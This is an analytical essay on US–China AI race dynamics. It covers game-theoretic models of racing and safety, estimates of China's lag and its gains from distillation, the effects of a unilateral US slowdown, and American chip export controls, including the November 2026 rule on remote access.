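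The example also allows only one change of position, from behind to level. In reality the leader might pull further ahead, especially through recursive self-improvement, which would make going without a deal worse for the follower, or the follower might overtake the leader, which would make it better. Nobody can directly measure China's chance of catching up, which depends on chips, electricity and how quickly ideas spread, as well as on how far behind it is. The next section covers estimates of that gap.

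The example treats each country as a single decision-maker with fixed values, although companies, armed forces and voters within it want different things. It also assumes that the payment has no effect on AI. That is reasonable for soybeans or lower tariffs, but advanced chips could help the follower catch up if the deal collapsed. The example also keeps the risk of disaster at 10% however close the race is, whereas in the published models the gap between the two sides affects how much risk each takes.

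### How the size of the gap affects risk-taking

The best-known model of an AI race, in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), suggests that a narrow lead is dangerous. Several teams compete to be the first to build transformative AI. Each has a given capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its safety level is its probability of avoiding a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one. The model also includes "enmity", which is 0 if a team does not care who wins and 1 if a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

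When every team knows the others' capabilities, the top team's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the top team chooses a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. To win, the second team would have to cut its safety below 0.2 and accept a success rate of less than 20%. It does no worse by staying behind, because the leader has a 40% chance of success, and the leader's success is worth half as much to the second team as its own. The top team therefore doesn't need to cut its safety further. With a lead of 0.5 and the same enmity, it could take every precaution and still win.

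In this model, a leader has both a safety reason and a selfish reason to want to keep its lead. This result assumes that the second team can threaten the leader but never wins. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary working paper, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) dropped that assumption and got a more complicated answer.

In their model, two states gain knowledge of a risky technology over time, partly by luck, so the one behind may catch up. In each period a state can wait or deploy the technology. If it deploys, it chooses between the most powerful version it can build and a weaker one that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, while losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by between 0 and 1, depending on the enmity between the states. A state that reaches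 the highest level of knowledge can no longer cause a disaster.

Whether a gap is more dangerous than a tie depends on enmity and on how well the laggard's less advanced technology works. If enmity is moderate or the technology works poorly, the laggard waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. If enmity is high and the technology works well, the laggard takes the risk of using a version it barely understands, because that is its only real chance of winning. Catching up would then make the race safer, since the laggard could get the same performance from a version it understood better. Stafford and colleagues proved this for certain ranges of the other parameters, using the product of enmity and the laggard's chance of deploying successfully. When the product is very small, neither a gap nor a tie carries any risk of disaster. A tie is riskier at middling values, and a gap is riskier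 at high values.

As a capable follower in a hostile relationship, China looks more like the laggard that gambles than the one that waits. A freeze would prevent the gamble while both sides kept to it. But it would also keep China close behind the United States, and if the freeze broke down, China might have the means and motive to cut corners. This is an inference from a stylised model with three levels of knowledge, in which the researchers studied the least risky outcome that the players' incentives allow. They warn against reading the results as advice to widen or narrow the gap, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. More enmity never makes the race safer in either model.

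Inspectors would also tell each side more about how close the race is. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that states compete less when they learn they are far apart but cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. In their model, public information was less risky overall than private information, except where a small lead made victory much more likely.

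None of these models lets states choose a moratorium. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, adds that option. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In its model, two states can pause or race towards superintelligence, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The result depends on how bad each state thinks losing control would be, compared with the value of winning safely. If both think it bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. If neither does, they race, and the temptation to race is greatest when they are nearly level. If their concern falls in between, both may prefer a joint pause but fear being the only one to stop.

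Roussel and colleagues also found an outcome in which the leader pauses because it is confident of winning and afraid of disaster, while the follower races. The follower sees a small chance to overtake and worries less about losing control. This resembles the starting numbers in the worked example, where the follower refuses a freeze that the leader wants. In both cases, the follower will pause too if it comes to fear disaster enough.

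The gap between leader and follower affects both whether a deal is possible and how dangerous the race is. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) modelled a bargain in which the follower gives up pursuing transformative AI and the leader shares its less advanced discoveries in return. In one numerical example, a follower one discovery behind preferred to race, and a leader three or more discoveries ahead preferred not to share, so both accepted the bargain only at a gap of two. When ordinary AI advances were worth less, a follower far enough behind stayed out of the race, in some cases even without a bargain.

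### Do followers always resist limits?

Followers sometimes want stricter limits than the leader does, provided those limits bind the leader. By the end of 1966, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty should stop nuclear weapons technology from spreading to countries that did not have it. Stafford and Trager write that many of those countries objected to a permanent division between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. They obtained a promise of help with civilian nuclear technology and a commitment that the nuclear powers would eventually give up their arsenals, though without a date.

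McGuire expects China to behave similarly if it falls far enough behind. He thinks Beijing would probably welcome even modest limits on American capabilities if it saw a wide and growing gap and regarded American AI as a profound threat. This resembles the variation in which the follower's chance of catching up falls to 5%. McGuire explains why China would negotiate but says less about why the United States would still offer anything, and in the example the leader's gain from a freeze roughly halves. China also did not ask for such limits at the one official AI dialogue held under Biden, in 2024. According to McGuire, the United States sent technical experts to discuss shared risks, and China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls.

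Being behind is only part of why China refuses to slow down. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao Wen, a member of China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026 that "Development is paramount" and that China should not restrict AI because of "one concern or another". A country in the lead could make the same argument. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that the Chinese government also treats AI as a tool for economic growth and global power. If growth matters most to Beijing, it might keep refusing limits even after catching up, and the United States would have to compensate it for lost growth as well as for the lost chance to catch up.

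Chinese suspicion of American motives does not rule out every limit, though. A China Daily editorial called the slowdown proposals "self-serving" but also argued that the two countries should cooperate where neither could manage the consequences alone, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. That position left room for limits that China had helped to write.

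The American position is harder to explain by the asymmetry alone. In the worked example, a leader that saw no risk of disaster should still want a freeze, because keeping its lead for certain is worth 80 and racing is worth only 71. Trump dismisses the danger, yet he has not proposed a freeze while the United States is ahead. He may expect the lead to grow, or doubt that China would comply. He may also think that slower progress would cost the American economy more than a secure lead is worth.

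American companies also have commercial reasons to resist a freeze. The Brussels Times reports that US models' share of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, fell from about 70% to about 30% in a year. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, charges $0.14 per million tokens (word fragments) of input for one of its models, while OpenAI charges $5 for GPT-5.5. American companies still dominate the expensive end of the market, where customers pay for the best model available. A freeze would stop them from releasing better models, while Chinese companies could keep cutting prices. The largest American data centre operators have also issued more than $350 billion in bonds in 2026, and would find that debt harder to repay if demand for computing power stopped growing.

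## What happens if the United States slows down alone?

The less the United States would lose by slowing down without China, the less it needs an agreement and the less it should concede to get one. Opponents of a slowdown think it would lose a great deal. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, said every month counted because the country was "only six to nine months ahead of China". A December 2026 essay in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, argues instead that Chinese companies owe so much of their speed to American ones that they would slow down if the American ones did, so Washington could regulate its own industry without a deal.

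### How far behind is China?

The research institute Epoch AI found that Chinese AI models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from 4 to 14 months. It combines many test results into a single score for each model and compares when each country's developers reach the same score. For example, an Alibaba model from July 2025 scored about 145, just above the 144 of a Google model from four months earlier. Each score has a margin of error of two or three points, so the lag between any two models is uncertain.

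Rankings of the newest models swing more widely. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared in July, after Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, beat the best American models in tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites). Kimi K3 ranked third on a broader index that month, but newer American models had pushed it down to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

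Epoch's more recent comparison, between GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, again showed a gap of six to seven months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which reports the figure, suggests the gap could grow to nine months as Chinese companies lose access to rented chips and American models. Some estimates are shorter. Britain's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind the American frontier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV.

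These estimates are based on when companies release their models, so they probably understate the American lead. OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best models internally for months before selling them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The ChinaTalk essay adds about two months for this, a personal estimate that would bring Epoch's average to nine months.

### How much does China gain from following?

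The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated how far behind China would be without American models to learn from. ChinaTalk sets out the calculation:

1. The top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad.
2. Judging by how AI capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage should give the United States a lead of about 13 months.
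3. Distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months for China, which leaves a lead of about 6.5 months.

The result is close to the lag that Epoch measured, which gives the calculation some support. But anything else that helped Chinese companies by the same amount, such as unusually efficient engineering, would fit the measured lag just as well.

The third step is the least certain. American companies now spend more than half their compute on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems repeatedly and learns from its successes. A Chinese company that uses distillation saves much of this effort by training on the finished solutions. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it trained on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model.

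The institute calibrated its estimate partly on DeepSeek's distillation experiments, in which the company copied its own model into smaller ones. These experiments may be a poor guide to how well a company can copy a rival's best model across every subject. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI reviewed the same experiments and other patchy evidence, and guessed that distillation makes compute go several times further, though probably not ten times further, which is what many Chinese companies would need. 80,000 Hours equates the institute's estimate to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips, which falls within Epoch AI's range.

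Sources disagree about how important distillation is. A joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), calls it the core of Chinese companies' strategy. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that it helps but argues that it is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* also points to genuine innovations in Chinese research papers. The agencies documented billions of tokens taken from American models. This shows that Chinese companies value the data, but it doesn't show how many months they gain from it.

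Distillation is only one benefit of being behind. The ChinaTalk essay calls these benefits "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. A follower can skip methods that the leader tried and abandoned. It can also wait to buy new training data and practice tasks, which suppliers first sell to American companies at a premium and then sell more widely at much lower prices a few months later. Some ideas also spread through theft, published research and gossip. The essay therefore tentatively puts China's total gain at somewhat more than 6.5 months.

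Some Chinese executives also see a limit to what they can gain by following. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese press report cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he thought copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would hardly ever let ByteDance take the lead. According to another report, the ban was due to fear of angering the White House.

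These estimates give a rough idea of how long the American lead would last if American companies stopped completely. Chinese companies could still learn from the American models already on sale, and at their present speed they would match them in about seven months. If they had to rely entirely on their own work, they would need about 13 months. They would then move ahead, though with no more advanced models to learn from. If American companies instead worked at half speed and China did not slow at all, a seven-month lead would last 14 months.

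### Limiting compute or automated research

The ChinaTalk essay considers two ways of slowing down. In the first, American companies accept limits on their compute or on their use of AI to automate AI research. The author expects the United States to lose part of its lead this way, but probably not all of it. One reason is that each step in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so a company that gives up half its compute loses much less than half its progress.

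In the Institute for Progress figures, a 16 to 1 advantage in compute gives the United States a 13-month lead before distillation. That advantage is four doublings, so if each doubling counts equally, each is worth about 3.25 months. Halving American compute would then cut the lead to just under 10 months. If distillation still let China close half of that gap, the United States would be about 5 months ahead instead of 6.5. If distillation still let China gain the full 6.5 months, the lead would be about 3 months. The first assumption seems more realistic, because China can't copy abilities that American models no longer have.

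A fixed cap is riskier for the United States than a proportional cut. If American companies could never use more than a set amount of compute, China would eventually pass that amount, however large the American lead was at the start. A unilateral cap would therefore need an expiry date or a rule for raising it as Chinese compute grew.

Limits on automated research could hurt the American position more than limits on compute would. A company with more chips can run more copies of its best model as researchers, and Epoch AI expects this to widen the gap between rich and poor developers even if their shares of compute stay the same. In April 2026, Epoch described the gains from automated research as perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive. Amodei now believes they have accelerated progress since the summer. If he is right, a ban on automated research would remove both the danger that worries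 him most and the advantage most likely to extend the American lead. Meanwhile, China could automate its own research, though with far fewer chips.

### Holding models back from release

In the other scenario, American companies keep building at full speed but test new models for longer before releasing them. The ChinaTalk article doesn't count this as pacing, because capabilities inside the companies grow as fast as before. The delay would probably preserve the real American lead and might widen it. If following American companies saves China six months, and those companies hold each model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies lose roughly six months of new material to learn from.

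The lead would look smaller to the public, though. With a public lag of seven months and an extra delay of six, customers would at first find American models only about a month ahead of Chinese ones. Some would switch, especially since Chinese models are cheaper. American companies would probably lose money, according to the ChinaTalk article, but probably not all of it would go to their Chinese rivals. The six leading Chinese companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours.

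Delaying a model's public release would give outside testers more time to find dangerous behaviour. It would not prevent accidents during training or internal use, and companies could still use the unreleased model to build the next one. A delay would therefore improve safety less than slowing development would. It would also give thieves more time to steal a model that China cannot buy.

### Could China keep going on its own?

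The case for slowing alone would fail if Chinese companies could replace what they now take from American companies with their own work. Chinese companies have produced important innovations, especially methods that make models cheaper to run, but Epoch AI sees no reason to expect them to innovate faster than richer rivals. Companies need compute to test new ideas, and the companies with the most compute developed modern language models and the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. American companies can also copy Chinese methods, particularly when Chinese companies publish their models.

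China's supply of researchers and electricity is less decisive than it appears. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. Qian adds that abundant power helps China run inefficient chips but cannot make up for its lack of advanced ones. A long American slowdown might persuade more researchers to leave the United States, though a chip shortage would still make Chinese companies less attractive to them.

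Chips could change the estimate more than either factor. The calculation assumes that the United States keeps a 16-to-1 advantage in compute. Each time China halved that ratio, the expected American lead would fall by about three months. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that Chinese hardware was closing the gap but still faced major bottlenecks. Epoch thinks the overall AI gap is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, but is less sure about the period after that. A one-year slowdown is therefore much safer for the United States than a five-year one.

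### Have the laboratories' defences worked?

Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their defences against distillation in 2026. They hide their models' full reasoning and use automated filters to detect customers who are trying to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards, ChinaTalk reports.

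Even a large cut in the data that Chinese companies collect from American models may leave enough for useful distillation. Epoch calculated that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model, while the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. If so, a 90% cut would have left MiniMax with 10 billion tokens, well above Epoch's estimate, and a 99% cut would have left 1 billion, below it. The comparison is approximate because a newer and stronger model might need more data than R1.

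The defences are also weaker for coding, the skill most relevant to automating AI research. Customers who use Claude to write software need to see the code it produces and the steps it takes, even if they can't see its reasoning. Chinese companies can run the code to check that it works and then train on it. Resellers called "transfer stations" give them access through other countries, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data.

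If defences against distillation succeeded, China would fall further behind. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. But China would also depend less on American progress, so it would not slow down any further when American companies did. Better defences therefore give the United States more time but weaken the argument that China would slow down with it.

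### What this does to each side's outside option

The worked example in the previous section left out the possibility that the leader slows down alone. Suppose that slowing alone halves the risk of disaster, from 10% to 5%, but raises the follower's chance of drawing level from 30% to 35%. The value of the leader's outside option then rises from 63.9 to 66.0, so it would rather slow alone than race. This holds as long as the follower's chance of drawing level is below about 42%.

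The follower's outside option also rises, because it gets a safer world and a better chance of catching up without giving anything up. It would then demand more to agree to a freeze, while the leader would be willing to offer less. Stronger defences against distillation would instead lower China's outside option. The last row of the table assumes that these defences cut China's chance of drawing level from 30% to 15% while both countries keep racing.

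| Without an agreement | Leader's outside option | Follower's outside option | Side payment that would secure a freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 63.9 | 26.1 | 6.5 to 14.5 |
| Leader slows alone | 66.0 | 29.0 | 9.4 to 12.4 |
| Both race, with better defences | 68.0 | 22.1 | 2.5 to 10.5 |

The possibility of slowing alone strengthens Washington's position only if Washington would do it, and Trump has refused. Qian doubts that a larger lead would change many minds. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States had to be before it could slow down, nobody had a clear answer. If American officials always want a bigger lead, they will keep racing without an agreement, even when the evidence suggests they could safely slow down. They will also have more reason to make concessions in return for Chinese restraint.

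## How much leverage do chips give the United States?

Access to AI chips is the most valuable thing the United States could offer China, or withhold from it, in a bargain over AI. Washington's leverage depends on how much computing power Chinese companies would lose without American permission, and on how soon they could replace it. The potential loss is large, because China makes only a small fraction of the AI chips the United States can supply. But Beijing has shown little interest in the chips Washington has been willing to license, and Washington won't license better ones.

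### From chip design to a refused licence

Several countries take part in making an AI chip. Nvidia and AMD, two American companies, design most of the advanced ones. They send the designs to a foundry, usually TSMC in Taiwan, which manufactures chips for other companies. Packaging companies then join the processor to fast memory, most of which comes from South Korea. The foundries buy their most important machines from a few suppliers in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan.

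American law reaches most of this chain, including chips that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, Washington claims authority over certain goods that foreign companies make with American technology or equipment. The October 2022 controls added two such rules and barred Americans anywhere from supporting Chinese factories that make certain advanced chips, according to Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China* (2022). The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign-made chip subject to these controls remains so after a foreign company builds it into a server. In December 2024 the Commerce Department extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and to more foreign-made goods (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*,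 2024).

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issues export licences and penalises companies that sell without them. Its *News and Updates* (2026) page describes two recent settlements. Bosch, a German company, agreed to pay $36 million for selling Huawei about $72 million of foreign-made sensors and software. Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay $252 million, twice the value of the machines it had sent to China through South Korea in 2021 and 2022. China had therefore been able to use the machines for at least three years before the penalty.

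To sell a controlled chip to a Chinese company, a supplier must apply to the bureau for a licence. Officials follow a published policy for each type of chip. Under a "presumption of denial" they normally refuse, while under case-by-case review they can decide either way. If they refuse, the Chinese company can buy weaker, Chinese-made or smuggled chips, or rent computing power abroad.

Chips can differ greatly in power. The Commerce Department compares them by "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) says that about 750 of Nvidia's H200 chips total 12 million on this measure, so each scores about 16,000. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives the same total for about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips,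 or roughly 36,000 each. A laboratory would need nearly 23,000 H200s to match 10,000 of the newer chips, and more electricity and cabling to run them. With only 10,000 H200s, the same training run would take more than twice as long.

### What Washington has been willing to sell

The United States was not offering China a bargain in October 2022. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022), national security adviser Jake Sullivan said Washington had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

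Companies could still sell chips that fell below the technical limits. The 2022 limits depended partly on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips, and Nvidia made versions for China that did this more slowly. In October 2023 the bureau replaced this test with one based on performance density, roughly a chip's computing power relative to its size. It also required companies to notify it before selling some chips just under the new limit, and extended licensing to 43 countries to prevent resale, as described in Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Nvidia responded with the H20, which met the new limits.

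In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, his administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, its broadest attempt to control chips. The rule would have required licences worldwide and limited how many chips many countries could buy. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

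In the same month, the Commerce Department told companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world would violate American export controls. It later softened this to a warning about the risks. China had protested through the trade-talks channel, and its Commerce Ministry said that even the softer version broke the understanding reached in Geneva, according to IstoÉ's *China diz que posição dos EUA sobre Huawei vai contra conversas*. So Beijing was already treating chip controls as part of the trade bargain, whether or not Washington had agreed to that.

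Restricting Nvidia's H20 chip gave the United States a concession it could offer China. The administration began requiring export licences for the chip in April 2025, which in practice banned its sale to China, and reversed course that summer. Nvidia, not China, would pay the US government 15% of the revenue from these sales. The reversal only restored Chinese buyers' access to a chip they could legally buy in March.

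Trump then set an upper limit on what he would sell. In November 2025 he said that the United States would not give other countries Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced at the time, though he left open the possibility of selling China a less advanced version. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, opposed even that. Infostart's *Donald Trump nem engedi külföldre az új amerikai AI-chipet* (2025) reported that he compared it to giving Iran weapons-grade uranium.

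The December 2025 decision on the H200 was a compromise between these positions. It allowed sales of an older but still powerful chip, this time for a 25% share. The bureau's January 2026 rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 on total processing performance and stay under a limit on memory speed, according to JD Supra. The H200 scores below 21,000, while the newer chips score well above it.

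The conditions were meant to give American customers priority. Under the text in the Federal Register (2026), a supplier may ship to China at most half as many of a given chip as it ships to customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could ship up to 500,000 to China. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use, and an independent laboratory must check each shipment before export. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the laboratory must do this in the United States but may test a sample instead of every chip.

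### China's reluctance to buy

Beijing was slow to accept the offer. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in November 2025 that the company was not seeking licences for China because Beijing had made clear it did not want Nvidia there. After Washington approved the H200, reports in July 2026 still described only small shipments. Trump said in November that Nvidia "didn't even sell that many" and called the H200 old, according to The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future*.

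Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November 2026 that the company had stopped shipping its licensed data-centre chips, including the H200, to China. The following Monday, a reporter asked whether Beijing was in talks to buy chips, and a Foreign Ministry spokesman only repeated China's objections to the controls, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*.

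Beijing hardly lets Chinese companies buy the H200. It may have wanted to reserve the market for Chinese chipmakers, or it may have been holding out for something better. Either way, the United States would gain little leverage by threatening to stop selling the chip or by offering to sell more.

Blackwell chips would be a more attractive offer, but Trump has postponed it. In an interview from Shenzhen in November, he said he would allow the sales "in two or three years", when Nvidia had something better. His term ends in January 2029, so he would be president for only the first part of that period. He also predicted that Blackwell would be obsolete in another year, so by his account China would be getting a chip well behind the best.

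Congress may also limit what the president can offer. The AI Overwatch Act, from the Republican senator Jim Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren, would block sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. It has reached the final negotiations on the annual defence bill, which Congress usually passes in December. If it became law, the president could not promise Xi the chips while the ban lasted, although he could blame Congress for the refusal.

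### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that American controls covered chips sold to China and to Chinese-owned companies abroad, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in a foreign data centre. Many lawyers doubted that export law, which governs the movement of goods and technology, applied to customers who only used a machine remotely. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would explicitly give the Bureau of Industry and Security the power to control remote use, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*.

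Some Chinese companies had apparently also bought chips outright through foreign subsidiaries. In mid-2026 the bureau issued guidance saying it would enforce licence requirements on these sales. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* attributes the gap to the May 2025 decision to stop enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. However, Mondaq's May 2025 account lists licence requirements for Chinese companies worldwide among the older rules that still applied, so the problem may have been enforcement more than the law. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they had already installed. Nobody has established how many there were, although Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* cites claims of hundreds of thousands.

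On 16 November 2026 the bureau extended its controls to rented chips. Its stated aim, The Vanguard USA reports, was to stop companies from evading the existing controls by using data centres in other countries remotely. The House bill would regulate remote access directly, whereas the bureau controls the supply of chips. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies a large amount of computing power. The threshold is 12 million in total processing performance, equivalent to those 750 H200s, which is enough for small customers but not for large training runs.

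The control covers companies based in Macau or in any of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It also covers their foreign subsidiaries. Suppliers separately need a licence to send advanced chips to anyone in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this second requirement if they report their transactions every month. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that shipments to the United Arab Emirates need licences, except those to buyers that Washington has already approved.

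| Example | Is a licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A Malaysian company buys advanced chips for a data centre in Malaysia | Yes, whoever its customers are |
| An American company buys them for its own data centre in Malaysia and serves no restricted customers | No, but monthly reports are required |
| The same American company rents the power of 2,000 H200s to a Chinese developer | Yes, because the rental exceeds the threshold |
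| A German data centre rents the power of 500 H200s to a Chinese developer | No, unless linked sites bring the total above the threshold |
| A Chinese shopping company rents computing power only to recommend products | No, if it qualifies for the exclusion and the exclusion is filed with the bureau |

Accounts differ on when the rule began. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reported that it took effect immediately, but Holland & Knight gives 19 November, the date of official publication. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from that date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The trade truce expires on 10 January, so the two governments will have to decide whether to extend it before the licence deadline. Officials will review applications case by case, so they could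 be generous or strict without rewriting the rule.

China objected the next day. Its Commerce Ministry said the measures departed from the two leaders' consensus and promised countermeasures if the United States persisted, but asked for consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*. The Foreign Ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction".

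The complaint about consensus refers to a tacit understanding behind the truce, in which Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions while China kept exporting minerals, according to the Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). American officials had already complained that rare earth magnets were arriving too slowly, so each side could claim that the other had broken the understanding first. Beijing nevertheless extended the suspension of its minerals ban a week after threatening countermeasures, but only until late January, so it can soon threaten to reimpose the ban.

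### How much computing power is at stake?

Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, puts China's output of AI chips at about 2% of American supply. An estimate from the Institute for Progress provides a rough check. Before the November rule, the institute expected China to get nearly a third of its advanced compute from rented foreign data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggled chips. That leaves about 60% for all other sources, including Chinese chips and Nvidia chips bought legally.

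The institute estimates that the leading American developers have 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones. If the same shares applied to these companies, the Chinese developers' compute, excluding rented and smuggled chips, would equal a little under 4% of the American total, and Chinese-made chips would account for only part of that. This is consistent with McGuire's figure. But the check applies a forecast for the whole country to a present-day comparison of companies, and it counts chips in use, while McGuire's figure is for production. It supports the conclusion that Chinese output is very small next to American supply, but not the exact percentage.

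By the institute's forecast, closing both routes would deprive China of at most about 40% of its expected compute. That would be a serious loss for a company planning a large training run. But if each halving of compute sets China back about 3.25 months, as the institute's figures imply, a 40% loss would add only about two and a half months to the American lead, before accounting for distillation.

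The November rule will probably achieve less than that. Smuggling was already illegal, so the new licences for five countries will help only if they make smuggling harder to hide. Some rentals will fall below the threshold or receive licences. Data centres must find out who ultimately owns their customers, and a Chinese developer has good reason to hide its ownership behind intermediaries. The rule also covers indirect customers, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes, but officials still have to identify them.

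Southeast Asia shows how difficult that may be. In January 2025 the chip analyst Dylan Patel said on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. He estimated that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. American companies built some of it, but he thought much of the rest was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

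Investigations are slow compared with the useful life of a chip. In 2024, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, and the Justice Department was still pursuing a criminal case in November 2026, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). Megaspeed says its business is lawful. If a case takes two years or more to resolve, a company that broke the rules could train several generations of models in the meantime.

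The bureau can also press governments. According to The Vanguard USA, it has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond by restricting imports or blacklisting companies. Such pressure could improve enforcement in places such as Malaysia, though it would use up some of Washington's influence there.

### Do the controls slow China or speed its self-sufficiency?

Supporters of the controls point to China's small chip output. After four years of restrictions and heavy investment, China still depends on foreign chips for a large part of its compute. It also struggles to expand production because the controls cover chipmaking machines and memory as well as finished chips. If this view is right, American leverage could last for many years, and Washington need not hurry into a bargain. But Washington needs the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to keep cooperating,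 because a Chinese chipmaker that could buy their best equipment would catch up much sooner.

Critics think the controls created the demand that Chinese chipmakers needed. A Chinese developer that can buy Nvidia chips has little reason to rewrite its software for Huawei's. Once Nvidia's chips are unavailable, Huawei gains customers, revenue and engineers who know its products. The Trump administration used a version of this argument to defend sales of Nvidia's H200 chip. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". On this view, American leverage shrinks every year, and Washington should either use it soon or keep selling chips so that China remains dependent.

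Investors seemed to believe both arguments. On the day after the November announcement, shares in the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai fell by as much as 6.5% and 6.8%, while shares in the chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 9%. Traders expected Chinese AI companies to suffer now and Chinese chip factories to gain orders. These are only expectations, but the two arguments are compatible, because a chip shortage can slow this year's training runs while the extra orders help pay for factories that later end the shortage.

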